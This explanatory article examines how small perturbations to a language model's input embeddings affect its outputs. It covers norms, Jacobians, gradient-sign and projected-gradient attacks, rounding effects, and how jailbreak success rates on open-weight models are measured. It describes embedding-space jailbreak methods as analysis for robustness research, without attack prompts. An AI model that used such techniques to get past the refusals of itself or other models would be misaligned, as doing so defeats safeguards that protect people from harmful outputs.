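# Small changes to a language model's input embeddings and what they show about adversarial robustness

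## Prompts as vectors and who can change them

Adversarial robustness is how well a machine-learning model keeps working as intended when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. Research on it developed around image classifiers. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) trace this research to a 2014 finding that changes too small for a person to notice in an input could make a neural network give the wrong answer. They describe the years since as an arms race in which later work showed that most proposed defences were flawed.

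A language model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers and computes on those. The numbers can change by arbitrarily small amounts, unlike letters, which are either the same or different. When researchers change the numbers slightly, the output sometimes changes sharply. Whether that matters when someone can only type text is a separate and harder question.

### From characters to a reply

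*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. In practice, models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Every model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, and a program called a tokenizer splits text into them.

Take the prompt "Thanks for all the", a worked example in the textbook chapter *Transformers*. The tokenizer splits it into four tokens and looks up each one's index in the vocabulary: 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224. The model holds a large table, the embedding matrix, with one row per vocabulary token and d columns. Row 5 is the token embedding of "Thanks", a vector of d numbers learned in training. The model copies out the four rows and stacks them into an array X with n = 4 rows and d columns. From this point on the characters play no part. (Some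 designs add a second vector to each row to mark its position in the prompt; others bring position in later, inside the layers.)

A stack of layers then transforms X. Inside each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier rows into later ones, so a change to the embedding of "Thanks" can affect every row after it. After the final layer, the model uses the last row to compute one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

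To generate text, the software picks one token at a time. It can take the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding, or draw one at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the random draw picks less likely tokens. If the pick is "fish", its embedding becomes the fifth row of X and the whole computation runs again. A long reply takes hundreds of these passes, each depending on all the earlier picks.

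Qwen3.5 9B, for example, is an open-weight model, meaning that its developer, Qwen, publishes the trained parameters for anyone to download. It has 32 layers, an embedding dimension of d = 4096 and 248,320 token embeddings (a few of them padding), so the embedding matrix alone holds about a billion numbers. A four-token prompt becomes 16,384 numbers.

In *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*, Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026) treat everything after the embedding step as a black box M, which takes an array and returns a reply, with some randomness. An embedding perturbation is an array δ of the same shape as X, and the perturbed model computes M(X + δ) instead of M(X). The rows of X + δ need not be the embeddings of any token.

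### The size of a change

Two norms, or measures of size, are common. The largest-coordinate norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the biggest absolute change to any single coordinate. The Euclidean length, ‖δ‖₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The two can differ widely for the same perturbation. Suppose d = 4096 and every coordinate of one token embedding moves by 0.003. The largest-coordinate norm is then 0.003, while the Euclidean length is √(4096 × 0.003²) = 64 × 0.003 = 0.192.

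That factor of 64 is √d, the largest possible ratio between the two norms for a single token. If a perturbation of length 0.192 changes only one coordinate, both norms equal 0.192. Random noise falls between these extremes. If each coordinate gets independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.003, the length is again close to 0.19, but the largest of the 4096 changes is typically around 0.011.

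A perturbation radius, the largest change an attacker may make or a proof covers, therefore means little until its norm is known. It also matters whether the radius applies to each token or to the whole prompt. If each of 100 tokens moves by 0.192 in the Euclidean norm, the whole prompt moves by 1.92. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) sets a radius per token, as a fraction of the average size of the model's token embeddings. This is sensible because embedding scales differ between models, so a radius of 0.19 may be tiny in one and large in another.

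### Which output changed

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines local sensitivity as how much a model's output distribution changes when its input changes slightly. The output distribution is a reasonable choice, but a researcher could also look at the raw scores, the probability of one particular answer, the token the software picks, the full reply, or whether the model refuses. A model can be sensitive by one of these measures but not by another.

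Tiny changes in a model's token scores can completely change its reply, even without an attack. Computers round when they add, so the order of addition affects the last digits of a sum, and that order depends partly on which requests a server processes together. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) describes how these last-bit differences flip the top token whenever two scores are nearly tied, even under greedy decoding. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's answers to maths problems across computing set-ups. Over 90% of examples diverged at some point with 16-bit numbers in the BF16 format, compared with 2.2% with 32-bit numbers.

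The outcome in these cases depends on the logit margin, the gap between the two highest scores. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the words "So long and thanks for" lead to "all" with probability 0.44 and "the" with 0.33, so the margin is ln(0.44/0.33), or about 0.29. The greedy choice changes only if a perturbation shrinks the margin by more than that, but even slightly more is enough. Every later word may then change too, because each generated word becomes part of the input for the next, so a large difference between two replies is weak evidence of a large change inside the model.

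The loss that an attacker measures can also fall sharply without visibly changing the model's replies. Attackers usually try to raise the probability of a chosen target answer, and the attack loss is typically minus the logarithm of that probability. Suppose a perturbation raises the probability of a harmful opening from one in a trillion to one in a million. The loss falls from 27.6 to 13.8, which looks like great progress on a graph, but someone sampling replies from the model would almost certainly see no difference.

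Experiments also show that two perturbations can have similar effects on one measure and different effects on another. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) corrupted the input text of GPT-2, an early and small language model, in several ways. Replacing 30% of tokens or 30% of words at random altered the generated text by nearly the same amount, 0.577 and 0.569 respectively on an edit-distance scale from 0 to 1. But the negative log-likelihood, which is high when the model gives the text a low probability, rose from 3.9 to 8.6 with token replacement and to 7.4 with word replacement.

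Refusal matters most for safety, but the other measures track it least well. A model can completely reword a refusal and still refuse, or it can stop refusing without helping anybody. For example, a change from a polite refusal to gibberish is a huge change in the output but is useless to an attacker. Dubey and colleagues sort replies into safe, unsafe and degenerate, with degenerate meaning off topic, hallucinated, or in another language with nothing harmful in them.

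### Who can write what

A threat model specifies what an attacker wants and what the attacker can change. For embedding perturbations, what the attacker can change matters more.

Someone running an open-weight model on their own hardware can write any numbers they like into X. Schwinn and colleagues proposed this embedding-space attack as a realistic threat in its own right. Their attacker need not respect any perturbation radius, and the resulting vectors correspond to no words. Less access will do as well: Dubey and colleagues need only the ability to add noise to the input array, with no knowledge of the weights. For this attacker the question of text never arises. (Such a person has other options, though, including retraining the model to drop its refusals, so resistance to embedding-space attacks alone would protect an open-weight model only so far.)

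Some deployed systems give a language model continuous vectors that don't come from its token embedding table. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) gives two examples. Models that accept images convert them into vectors and place those among the text embeddings, and some retrieval systems encode documents as vectors and insert them directly instead of using tokens. An outsider who controls the image therefore has some continuous control over X, limited to the vectors the image encoder can produce. Image input is an ordinary feature of current models, and Qwen3.5 9B, for example, has a vision encoder.

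The user of a text interface can only choose characters, which the tokenizer turns into tokens, so every row of X must be a row of the embedding matrix. Fort compares this with writing vectors directly by counting the bits each allows a person to choose. Choosing one token from Qwen3.5's vocabulary means picking from at most 248,320 options, which is just under 18 bits. Writing one vector of 4096 numbers at 16 bits each means choosing 65,536 bits. Fort cautions that a trained model might not use all that precision, but the gap would still be very large.

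Xhonneux and colleagues compare two sets of allowed changes to a prompt. In a typical text attack, the attacker appends m tokens of their choice. In the continuous version, the attacker adds to each of the prompt's embeddings a vector δᵢ with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε, where ε is the radius. Neither set contains the other, because a text attack can make larger changes and a continuous attack can produce embeddings that match no token.

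### Jailbreaks and success rates

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give a harmful answer it was trained to refuse. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) formalise jailbreaks that use text prompts. An attack transforms a harmful request P into a new prompt P′, the model responds, and a judge (a person, a keyword filter or another model) marks the response 1 for success or 0 for failure. The attack success rate is the share of requests marked 1. They distinguish the judge from the true criterion it stands in for, which usually cannot be checked directly.

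This number can depend heavily on how many tries the attacker gets and how success is judged. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, note that if each independent try succeeds with probability p, at least one of K tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. At p = 0.01, that is 1% for a single try and about 60% for 90 tries, with no improvement in the attack. The judge matters at least as much. Attacks that translated requests into less common languages scored 96.0% when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% when a language model graded the answers for substance. On one of the models, most of the replies inspected just translated the request back into English.

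In what amounts to a control, Nguyen and colleagues also sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B-Chat, an older open-weight model, 100 times each, with the wording unchanged and ordinary random sampling. The keyword judge counted all 50 as jailbroken, and the model judge counted half. Some attacks, such as the one by Dubey and colleagues, add random noise and redraw it until something works. Part of their success may come from the repeated tries alone, so a fair comparison has to give the unchanged prompt as many tries.

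Chouldechova and colleagues limit their framework to attacks made through prompting, because attacks that rely on access to the weights need a different set-up. A difference between an embedding-space success rate and a text success rate therefore shouldn't be read as a difference in attack quality, since the attackers have different access to the model.

### The step from vectors to text

Small changes to a model's input vectors can change its output sharply, and people often infer from this, in passing, that somebody typing text can jailbreak it. Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, studies classifiers that flag harmful prompts, and asks when one provably gives the same verdict for all inputs whose embeddings lie within a given radius of the original, measured by the largest change in any coordinate. The paper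 describes this set as capturing synonyms and paraphrases as well as small continuous shifts, though it grants that relating the radius to particular text edits requires separate calibration. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses the same kind of set around the embeddings of a small model, but says that such a small radius represents continuous perturbations and excludes word substitutions. A paraphrase that uses more or fewer tokens is never in either set, whatever the radius, because each set contains only arrays with the same number of rows as the original.

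Spelled out, the inference needs at least four premises:

1. A harmful vector exists nearby. Some small perturbation leads to a harmful answer, as opposed to a merely different one.
2. Text can express it. Some sequence of tokens has embeddings that produce the same effect.
3. A search can find that text, with the access, time and computing power an attacker actually has.
4. A lower attack loss means a harmful answer. The quantity that the search drives down has to track what a careful judge would call harm.

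None of these follows from the one before. A harmful vector may have no tokens near it. A suitable string may exist among the 248,320ⁿ candidates of length n but be impossible to find with any practical search. An attack may also produce its target opening but nothing useful after it. Schwinn and colleagues chose affirmative openings as targets because a model that starts by agreeing tends to carry on, but they also saw replies that went off course and kept repeating the same phrase.

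A model can still be unsafe if a premise fails, because persuasion and role-play can also jailbreak it, with prompts that look nothing like the original request and don't rely on small perturbations. A model can also be robust overall despite having one sensitive spot. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* shows that a uniform bound on local sensitivity is enough for high overall robustness, but high robustness implies only that sensitivity is low on average.

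A looser, statistical form of the inference doesn't need any particular vector to become text. Perhaps models that give way easily to embedding-space attacks also tend to give way to text attacks, because both exploit the same weakness. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained to suppress hazardous biology knowledge. The success of embedding-space attacks at recovering the knowledge correlated with the success of text attacks. The success of the paper's tampering attacks as a group, which also include changes to the weights, correlated less closely with that of a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute. For jailbreaks, the paper compared only nine models and found no clear evidence of a reliable correlation between tampering and text attacks.

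## Gradients, Jacobians and the local response of a model

A harmful vector can exist near a prompt only if small perturbations move the model's output far enough. Calculus gives a way to measure this. From the embeddings up to the logits, a typical language model is a smooth function of its input vectors, so close to any given prompt it behaves almost like a matrix. (There are exceptions. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, notes that mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their components, can jump where the choice of components changes.)

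### The first-order expansion

Let f be the function from the input vectors x to some output of interest. A common choice of output is the final hidden state, the last row of the array after the final layer, from which the model computes its logits. When x moves to x + δ, coordinate i of the output changes by about Σⱼ (∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ)δⱼ, as long as the move is short enough for the derivatives to stay nearly constant along it. Written for all coordinates at once, this is the first-order expansion:

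f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ

The Jacobian J is the matrix with ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ in row i and column j. For a small perturbation δ, f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ. The error of this approximation shrinks with the square of δ's size, so halving δ halves Jδ but cuts the error to about a quarter.

For a prompt of n tokens, J consists of n blocks, one for each token, and the total change is J₁δ₁ + … + Jₙδₙ. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu et al., 2026) uses these blocks to measure how much each token influences the next prediction. With the hidden state as output, each block is a d × d matrix, and computing one takes d backward passes (runs of backpropagation, which computes derivatives from the output back to the input). For a single output direction v, one backward pass gives vᵀJₜ for every token. The length of vᵀJₜ is the furthest that a perturbation of token t can move the output along v, per unit of perturbation.

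An attack loss is a single number, so its Jacobian has one row, the gradient g, which one backward pass can compute.

Some measures of change in a model's output have no first-order term. Liu and colleagues measure the change in the whole output distribution by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The divergence is therefore at its minimum when δ = 0, so its gradient there is zero, and it grows roughly with the square of the perturbation's size. Making a small perturbation ten times smaller reduces the divergence to about a hundredth of its value, but reduces the change in the logits to about a tenth.

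The ordinary Jacobian describes how a model responds to small perturbations, but the similarly named "detached Jacobian" does not. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, computed the detached Jacobian by freezing the nonlinear parts of several models at their values for one prompt, which leaves a linear system. This matrix reproduces the model's output for that prompt with a relative error of about one in a million, but Golden notes that it fails for neighbouring inputs. The swish function, which many models use inside their layers, shows why. Swish multiplies x by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on x. At x = 1 this multiplier is 0.73, so the frozen version has a slope of 0.73, but the true slope is 0.93 because the multiplier also rises with x.

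### Gains along directions

The singular value decomposition breaks any matrix J into simple pieces. It gives a set of perpendicular unit directions v₁, v₂, … in the input, matching perpendicular directions u₁, u₂, … in the output, and singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0. A step along vᵢ comes out along uᵢ, multiplied by σᵢ. Each singular value is therefore a gain, and for a general perturbation

‖Jδ‖² = Σᵢ σᵢ²⟨δ, vᵢ⟩²

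where ⟨δ, vᵢ⟩ is the component of δ along vᵢ.

The worst perturbation of a given length lies entirely along v₁ and has gain σ₁. A random perturbation has, on average, 1/d of its squared length in each of the d directions, so its root-mean-square gain is √(Σᵢ σᵢ²/d). If all the singular values were equal, random and worst-case perturbations would have the same gain. If only σ₁ were above zero, the root-mean-square gain of a random perturbation would be √d times smaller than the worst-case gain, or 64 times smaller at d = 4096.

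Trained networks fall between these extremes. *JIVE* (2026), which studies image generators, found that random perturbations mostly failed to change the final image meaningfully, and that the singular values it measured in two models fell off rapidly. *Chaos in reason* (2026) measured gains inside each layer of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. The feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, had a top gain above 1 in every layer, and in all but the first few layers they also enlarged random perturbations on average. The normalisation steps between blocks rescale the vectors and counteract this growth. Across the whole network, perturbations grew quickly in the first few layers, held steady through the middle and shrank again near the end.

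The same factor of √d appears when the output is one number. A perturbation of length ε along the gradient changes the loss by ε‖g‖₂, while a random one of the same length typically changes it by ε‖g‖₂/√d. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) analyzed a linear classifier with 2500 inputs and found that random noise had to be at least 15 times larger than the worst perturbation to change the classifier's answer.

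An attacker who controls only some input directions can still do much better than random noise. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) considers an attacker who can choose any perturbation within a random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space. For linear classifiers, this attacker needs a perturbation about √(d/m) times as large as an unrestricted attacker does, which is only 10 times as large when m is 1% of d. The result is relevant to someone who controls only an image given to the model, although the vectors an image encoder can produce are not a random subspace.

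### The worst small step

Suppose an attacker wants to raise a score, such as the log-probability of a target answer, and g is the gradient of that score. To first order, a perturbation δ raises the score by Σⱼ gⱼδⱼ. The best δ depends on which norm limits its size.

If no coordinate may change by more than ε, the attacker can treat each coordinate separately, adding ε where gⱼ is positive and subtracting ε where it is negative. This gradient-sign step, δ = ε sign(g), raises the score by ε Σⱼ|gⱼ|. If instead the Euclidean length of δ may not exceed ε, the best δ points along the gradient. This normalised-gradient step, δ = εg/‖g‖₂, raises the score by ε‖g‖₂.

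For a gradient g = (3, 4) and ε = 0.1, the gradient-sign step is (0.1, 0.1), with a gain of 0.7, and the normalised step is (0.06, 0.08), with a gain of 0.5. The gradient-sign step has the larger gain only because its norm permits a longer step. Its Euclidean length is 0.14, compared with 0.1 for the normalised step, and in 4096 dimensions it would be 64 times as long as the normalised step. If each token has its own radius, the attacker normalises each token's gradient separately and perturbs every token by the full radius. A single radius for the whole prompt instead puts most of the perturbation on the tokens with the largest gradients.

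A single step relies on the gradient staying the same all the way to the edge of the allowed region. Projected gradient descent avoids that assumption by taking many smaller steps. The attacker starts from δ = 0 (or a random point), computes the gradient at x + δ, and takes a short step in the best direction for the chosen norm. If δ is now outside the radius, the attacker projects it back to the nearest allowed point, by clipping every coordinate at ±ε for the largest-coordinate norm or scaling δ down to length ε for the Euclidean norm. The attacker then computes a new gradient and repeats. Each round requires one forward and one backward pass. The method can get stuck at a point where every small step weakens the attack, so a failed search doesn't prove that no harmful perturbation exists.

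An attacker's gradient usually differs from v₁, the input direction that moves the hidden state the most. If w is the direction in which the hidden state must move to raise the score, the gradient with respect to the input is Jᵀw. This product weights each singular direction by its gain and by how closely its effect on the hidden state aligns with w. A perturbation along v₁ might only replace one refusal with another. A large top singular value alone is therefore poor evidence that a model is easy to attack.

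The Jacobian also describes the model only near one input. A guarantee for a whole region needs a bound on the gain at every point in it, which a Lipschitz constant provides. The gradient gives a quick estimate of the effect of replacing one token with another, but the estimate can be inaccurate because the change in the embedding is seldom small.

### From pixels to word embeddings

These methods come from research on images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. After the discovery of adversarial examples in 2014, researchers had suspected extreme nonlinearity instead. Even in a linear model, many tiny input changes can add up to a large change in output. If a linear score has n inputs and weights of average size m, a gradient-sign step changes no input by more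 than ε but raises the score by εmn, which keeps growing as inputs are added.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a logistic regression, a purely linear model, that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. Gradient-sign perturbations with ε = 0.25, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, raised the error rate to 99%. The same one-step method also fooled deep networks, which the researchers took as evidence that those networks are close to linear too.

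Later results count against that last inference. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks made of many linear pieces joined together. The original image and its adversarial version lay on different pieces, and the network had significantly more bends along the gradient-sign direction than along random ones. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that one-step attacks on ImageNet, a large image collection, produced error rates of about 63% to 69% for every ε from 2 to 32. If the network were roughly linear over that range, a step sixteen times as large should have done far more damage. So the gradient can give a good direction for an attack but predict the size of its effect poorly, and attackers soon moved to repeated steps, as *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) recounts. These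 results don't undermine the argument about adding up many small changes, because it only requires the network to be roughly linear over very short distances.

In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) used adversarial training to improve a text model, which they believed had not been done before. Because words can't change by small amounts, they perturbed the word embeddings, taking one normalised-gradient step per training example. They also had to rescale the embeddings to a standard size, because otherwise a model could learn embeddings so large that a perturbation of any fixed size would have little effect.

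When Miyato and colleagues trained models to classify film reviews as positive or negative, the baseline model got 7.39% of test examples wrong. Training with random noise reduced this to 7.20%, and training with adversarial perturbations reduced it to 6.21%. They explain that noise helped less because, in many dimensions, an average noise vector is almost perpendicular to the gradient. Their aim was a more accurate classifier, and they said explicitly that the method was not a defence, since a perturbed embedding corresponds to no word and an attacker presumably has no access to the embedding layer. Attackers with that access became realistic only with open-weight models.

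### A worked example: "The capital of France is"

*Numerical Instability and Chaos* (Islam, Villarreal and colleagues, 2026) reports singular values for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model with d = 4096, on the prompt "The capital of France is". The output is the final hidden state. The largest value is 615.3, the second is 386.9, the fiftieth is 31.1 and the 4096th, which is the last, is about 3 × 10⁻⁹.

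Islam and colleagues don't specify which token's embedding these values refer to. They describe the input space as 4096-dimensional, which is the size of one embedding, so the values appear to cover a single token. Perturbing another token of the same prompt could give quite different gains.

By the first-order expansion, a step of length 0.01 along v₁ should move the hidden state by 0.01 × 615.3, or about 6. The same step along the last direction should move it by a negligible 3 × 10⁻¹¹.

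The four published values are also enough to estimate the effect of random noise fairly well. The top two imply a root-mean-square gain of at least √((615.3² + 386.9²)/4096), or about 11. Because singular values come in descending order, numbers 3 to 49 lie between 31.1 and 386.9, and those after the fiftieth are at most 31.1. Using the lowest and highest possible values for these gives a gain of between about 12 and 53 for a random direction. Random noise of length 0.01 would then move the hidden state by roughly 0.1 to 0.5, compared with 6 in the worst case. Noise is still far from harmless, because an attacker who can only add noise could make up the difference by using a radius 12 to 52 times larger.

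The effect of a shift of length 6 in the hidden state depends on its direction. The model computes each token's logit as the dot product of the hidden state with a stored vector for that token. If the two leading tokens have vectors w₁ and w₂, a shift Δh changes the logit margin between them by (w₁ − w₂)·Δh. A shift perpendicular to w₁ − w₂ does not change this margin, even if the shift is long.

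### Where the derivative stops describing the program

The Jacobian describes the model as an exact function on real numbers, but a computer rounds after almost every operation, and at very small scales the rounding error dominates. Islam and colleagues mainly study this effect. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B on prompts from TruthfulQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. They used 100 prompts from each set for Llama and 10 for GPT-OSS. Most runs used 32-bit numbers, and some were repeated in 16-bit BF16 and in 64-bit. For a step of size ε along a unit direction v, they measured the effective gain ‖f(x + εv) − f(x)‖/ε, which should approach ‖Jv‖ as ε shrinks.

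It didn't. They found three regimes instead:

- **No change.** For the smallest steps, the output stays identical to the last bit. A 32-bit number near 0.01 has neighbours about 10⁻⁹ away, so a computer that adds 10⁻¹² to it gets the same number back.
- **Rounding-dominated jumps.** Slightly larger steps change a few stored digits, and the differences spread through the layers. At ε = 10⁻¹⁰, directions with hugely different singular values, single coordinates and a random direction all showed similar growth.
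- **True signal.** At ε = 0.1, directions with larger singular values again produced larger changes, broadly as the Jacobian predicts.

The boundaries move with the number format, to larger steps in BF16 and much smaller ones in 64-bit, but the pattern stays the same.

Islam and colleagues report average gains in the millions (8.8 million for Llama on TruthfulQA) but a median gain of exactly zero, because most steps had no effect and a few caused a jump. The averages are so large because the gain is the change in output divided by a tiny step. A jump of 0.0001 over a step of 10⁻¹⁰ counts as a gain of a million, though the output has hardly moved. The largest drift they measured over a whole series of steps was 0.0146 for Llama on TruthfulQA and under 0.0004 in the other three combinations of model and prompt set. By comparison, the worst-case step of 0.01 described above should move the hidden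 state by 6.

They also measured how far they could move the input along each of the 4096 singular directions before any bit of the output changed. The distance was around 10⁻¹⁰ in every direction, regardless of the singular value. In the plane of v₁ and v₂, it varied with the angle by a factor of about four (described in the text as four orders of magnitude, but the values given run from 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ to 7.0 × 10⁻¹¹). These limits reflect the spacing of stored numbers, so they are weak evidence of how the model responds to larger changes.

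Averaging over nearby inputs can still approximately recover the true derivative. A single measurement with a small step along v₁ gave a gain of over 900, which is impossible for a matrix whose largest singular value is 615. When Islam and colleagues averaged over 100 slightly shifted copies of the input, the estimate was near 600.

Jones shows how the two kinds of error trade off in a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, whose average predicted embedding is fed back in as its next input. He estimated derivatives from pairs of nearby inputs in 64-bit arithmetic and compared them with exact derivatives from automatic differentiation. As the step h shrank, the error first fell in proportion to h², because the function is closer to a straight line over a shorter interval. Below about 3 × 10⁻⁶, the error rose in proportion to 1/h, because a fixed rounding error was divided by a smaller step. Automatic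 differentiation avoids this problem because it applies the rules of calculus to each operation and uses no step size.

Above the rounding floor, the first-order expansion can be accurate over a useful range. *Chaos in reason* perturbed its model's embeddings in FP16, a 16-bit format finer than BF16, and measured the resulting change in the middle layers. As the perturbation radius shrank, the change shrank in proportion to the radius to the power 0.993, where exact proportionality would give 1, until it reached a floor of about 0.0005 set by the spacing of FP16 numbers.

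### How a small margin becomes a different reply

Rounding errors and deliberate perturbations both change the reply by shrinking the top token's logit margin until another token overtakes it. These flips therefore occur mostly where the top tokens are nearly tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* ran Qwen2.5-0.5B in FP16 on the same sequences, alone and in batches of 32. Out of 32,640 predictions, 62 changed, and all 62 had a margin below 0.05, although only 4.3% of predictions were that close. A comparison of number formats on one chip found 320 flips in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in 32-bit. The smallest observed change in the margin was 0.0625 in BF16, so logits move in quite coarse steps in that format.

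*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025; also published as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*) gives an example of such a flip. In one BF16 run, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same prompt, "have" got 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The logit margin was 0.125 in the first run and practically zero in the second, a difference of one or two BF16 steps.

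A perturbation to the embeddings can change an output token well after it is applied. *Chaos in reason* found that in about 90% of its pairs of runs, both runs produced identical tokens for a while after a tiny perturbation, then one token differed and the runs separated quickly. Before that token, the difference was visible only in the hidden states and sometimes shrank.

*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared replies in BF16 and FP16. TinyLlama-1.1B's answers diverged on 59 of 100 maths problems. The median margin where they diverged was about 0.00001, and 30 of the 59 were exact ties. At matched points in the answers that agreed, the median was about 5.9. Softmax probabilities are also more sensitive to changes in the margin near a tie. With two candidate tokens, the leading token's probability p changes with the margin at a rate of p(1 −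 p), which is 0.25 at a tie but about 0.0027 at a margin of 5.9, roughly 90 times smaller.

Even when a model's reply changes, its correctness often doesn't. On programming tasks, Du and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct wrote identical text in both formats only 26.2% of the time, but the two programs either both passed or both failed the tests in 97.6% of cases. Its maths answers were less stable, with 19% changing between right and wrong.

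### Why a near-tie is not a jailbreak

Islam and colleagues also moved the embeddings of "The capital of France is" to a point where the top two tokens had nearly equal logits, then tried a grid of further perturbations no larger than 10⁻⁸ in either of two directions. The top token changed irregularly across the grid, forming roughly 800 separate regions, and about 16% of neighbouring cells had different top tokens. This happened even when one of the two directions was v₄₀₉₆, whose gain is practically zero.

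The experiment shows how rounding settles a tie, but the researchers had to construct the tie. In their tests on ordinary prompts, the margin averaged between 0.54 and 0.98, and in three of the four combinations of model and prompt set, microscopic perturbations left it unchanged to four decimal places. Some of their prompts were harmful requests from AdvBench, but they measured hidden states and margins and didn't test whether any perturbation led to a harmful answer.

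Even a real near-tie is of little use to an attacker. The two leading tokens have almost the same probability, so random sampling would already pick the runner-up about as often as the leader. If the leader starts a refusal and the runner-up starts a harmful answer, the model is unsafe without any perturbation, and repeated sampling could reveal this. In most cases both tokens are harmless, like "know" and "have". A jailbreak has to overturn a refusal that the model strongly prefers, which takes a perturbation big enough to move the margin a long way in a chosen direction. Perturbations of that size are in the regime of true signal, where gradients work and rounding has little effect.

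If rounding tended to break refusals, the effect should appear even without an attack. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, tested this by sending the same prompts to models alone and in batches. In three small models, 0.51% of automatically scored safety judgements changed. A manual review of 63 candidates left 17 real changes in behaviour, which implies a rate of about 0.16%. Across 15 models, 159 changes went from compliance to refusal and 81 went from refusal to compliance. In a separate test that varied the other requests being processed at the same time, 28 of 31 changes were towards unsafe answers, but Kadadekar found no overall effect on safety. When 55 of the unstable cases were rerun on one server, 22 flipped again with standard software and none did with software that fixes the order of the arithmetic.

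## Lipschitz bounds for transformers and the guarantees they give

Proving that no embedding perturbation within a given radius can succeed requires a Lipschitz constant, which bounds how much the output can change relative to the input everywhere within that radius. Researchers have used Lipschitz constants to prove useful guarantees for image classifiers. For language models, the bounds they can prove are so large that they guarantee almost nothing, mainly because of the depth of transformers and the way attention works.

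### Global and local constants

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) calls a function f K-Lipschitz if ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs. The smallest such K is the global Lipschitz constant, and any larger K is only an upper bound on it. For example, tanh has a constant of 1 because its slope never exceeds 1, while the exponential function has no constant because its slope grows without limit.

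For a differentiable function, the global constant equals the largest value of the Jacobian's top singular value σ₁ over all inputs. Along a straight line from x to x′, the output moves by at most σ₁ per unit of distance at each point, so its total movement is at most the largest σ₁ times the distance from x to x′. A short enough step along v₁ from the point where σ₁ is largest moves the output at an average rate arbitrarily close to that maximum.

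The same argument, applied inside a ball around one prompt, gives a local constant that holds only in that ball. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, instead define the local constant at a single input as σ₁. By that definition, the value of 615.3 that Islam and colleagues measured for "The capital of France is" is a local constant. The model's global constant, if it has one, is therefore at least 615.3. This value gives no guarantee for even a small ball around the prompt, since the gain may be higher a short distance away.

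### How bounds multiply through layers

Kim and colleagues note that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for simple networks, so in practice the computation required grows very quickly with network size. Researchers instead bound each component and combine the bounds. If f stretches distances by at most Lip(f) and g by at most Lip(g), applying f and then g stretches them by at most Lip(g) × Lip(f). For a matrix, the constant is its largest singular value. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives constants of about 1.1 for swish and 1.13 for GELU, two common nonlinearities.

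If each of a model's 32 layers has a Lipschitz bound of 10, the bound for the whole model is 10³². Residual connections can also increase the bound. Each transformer block adds its output to its input, so the Lipschitz constant of the result, x + block(x), can be as large as 1 + Lip(block). Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* that a block with a constant of only 1 can therefore double the bound. A 32-layer transformer has 64 such blocks, one for attention and one for feed-forward processing in each layer, so if each block has a constant of 1, the bound for the model can reach 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹.

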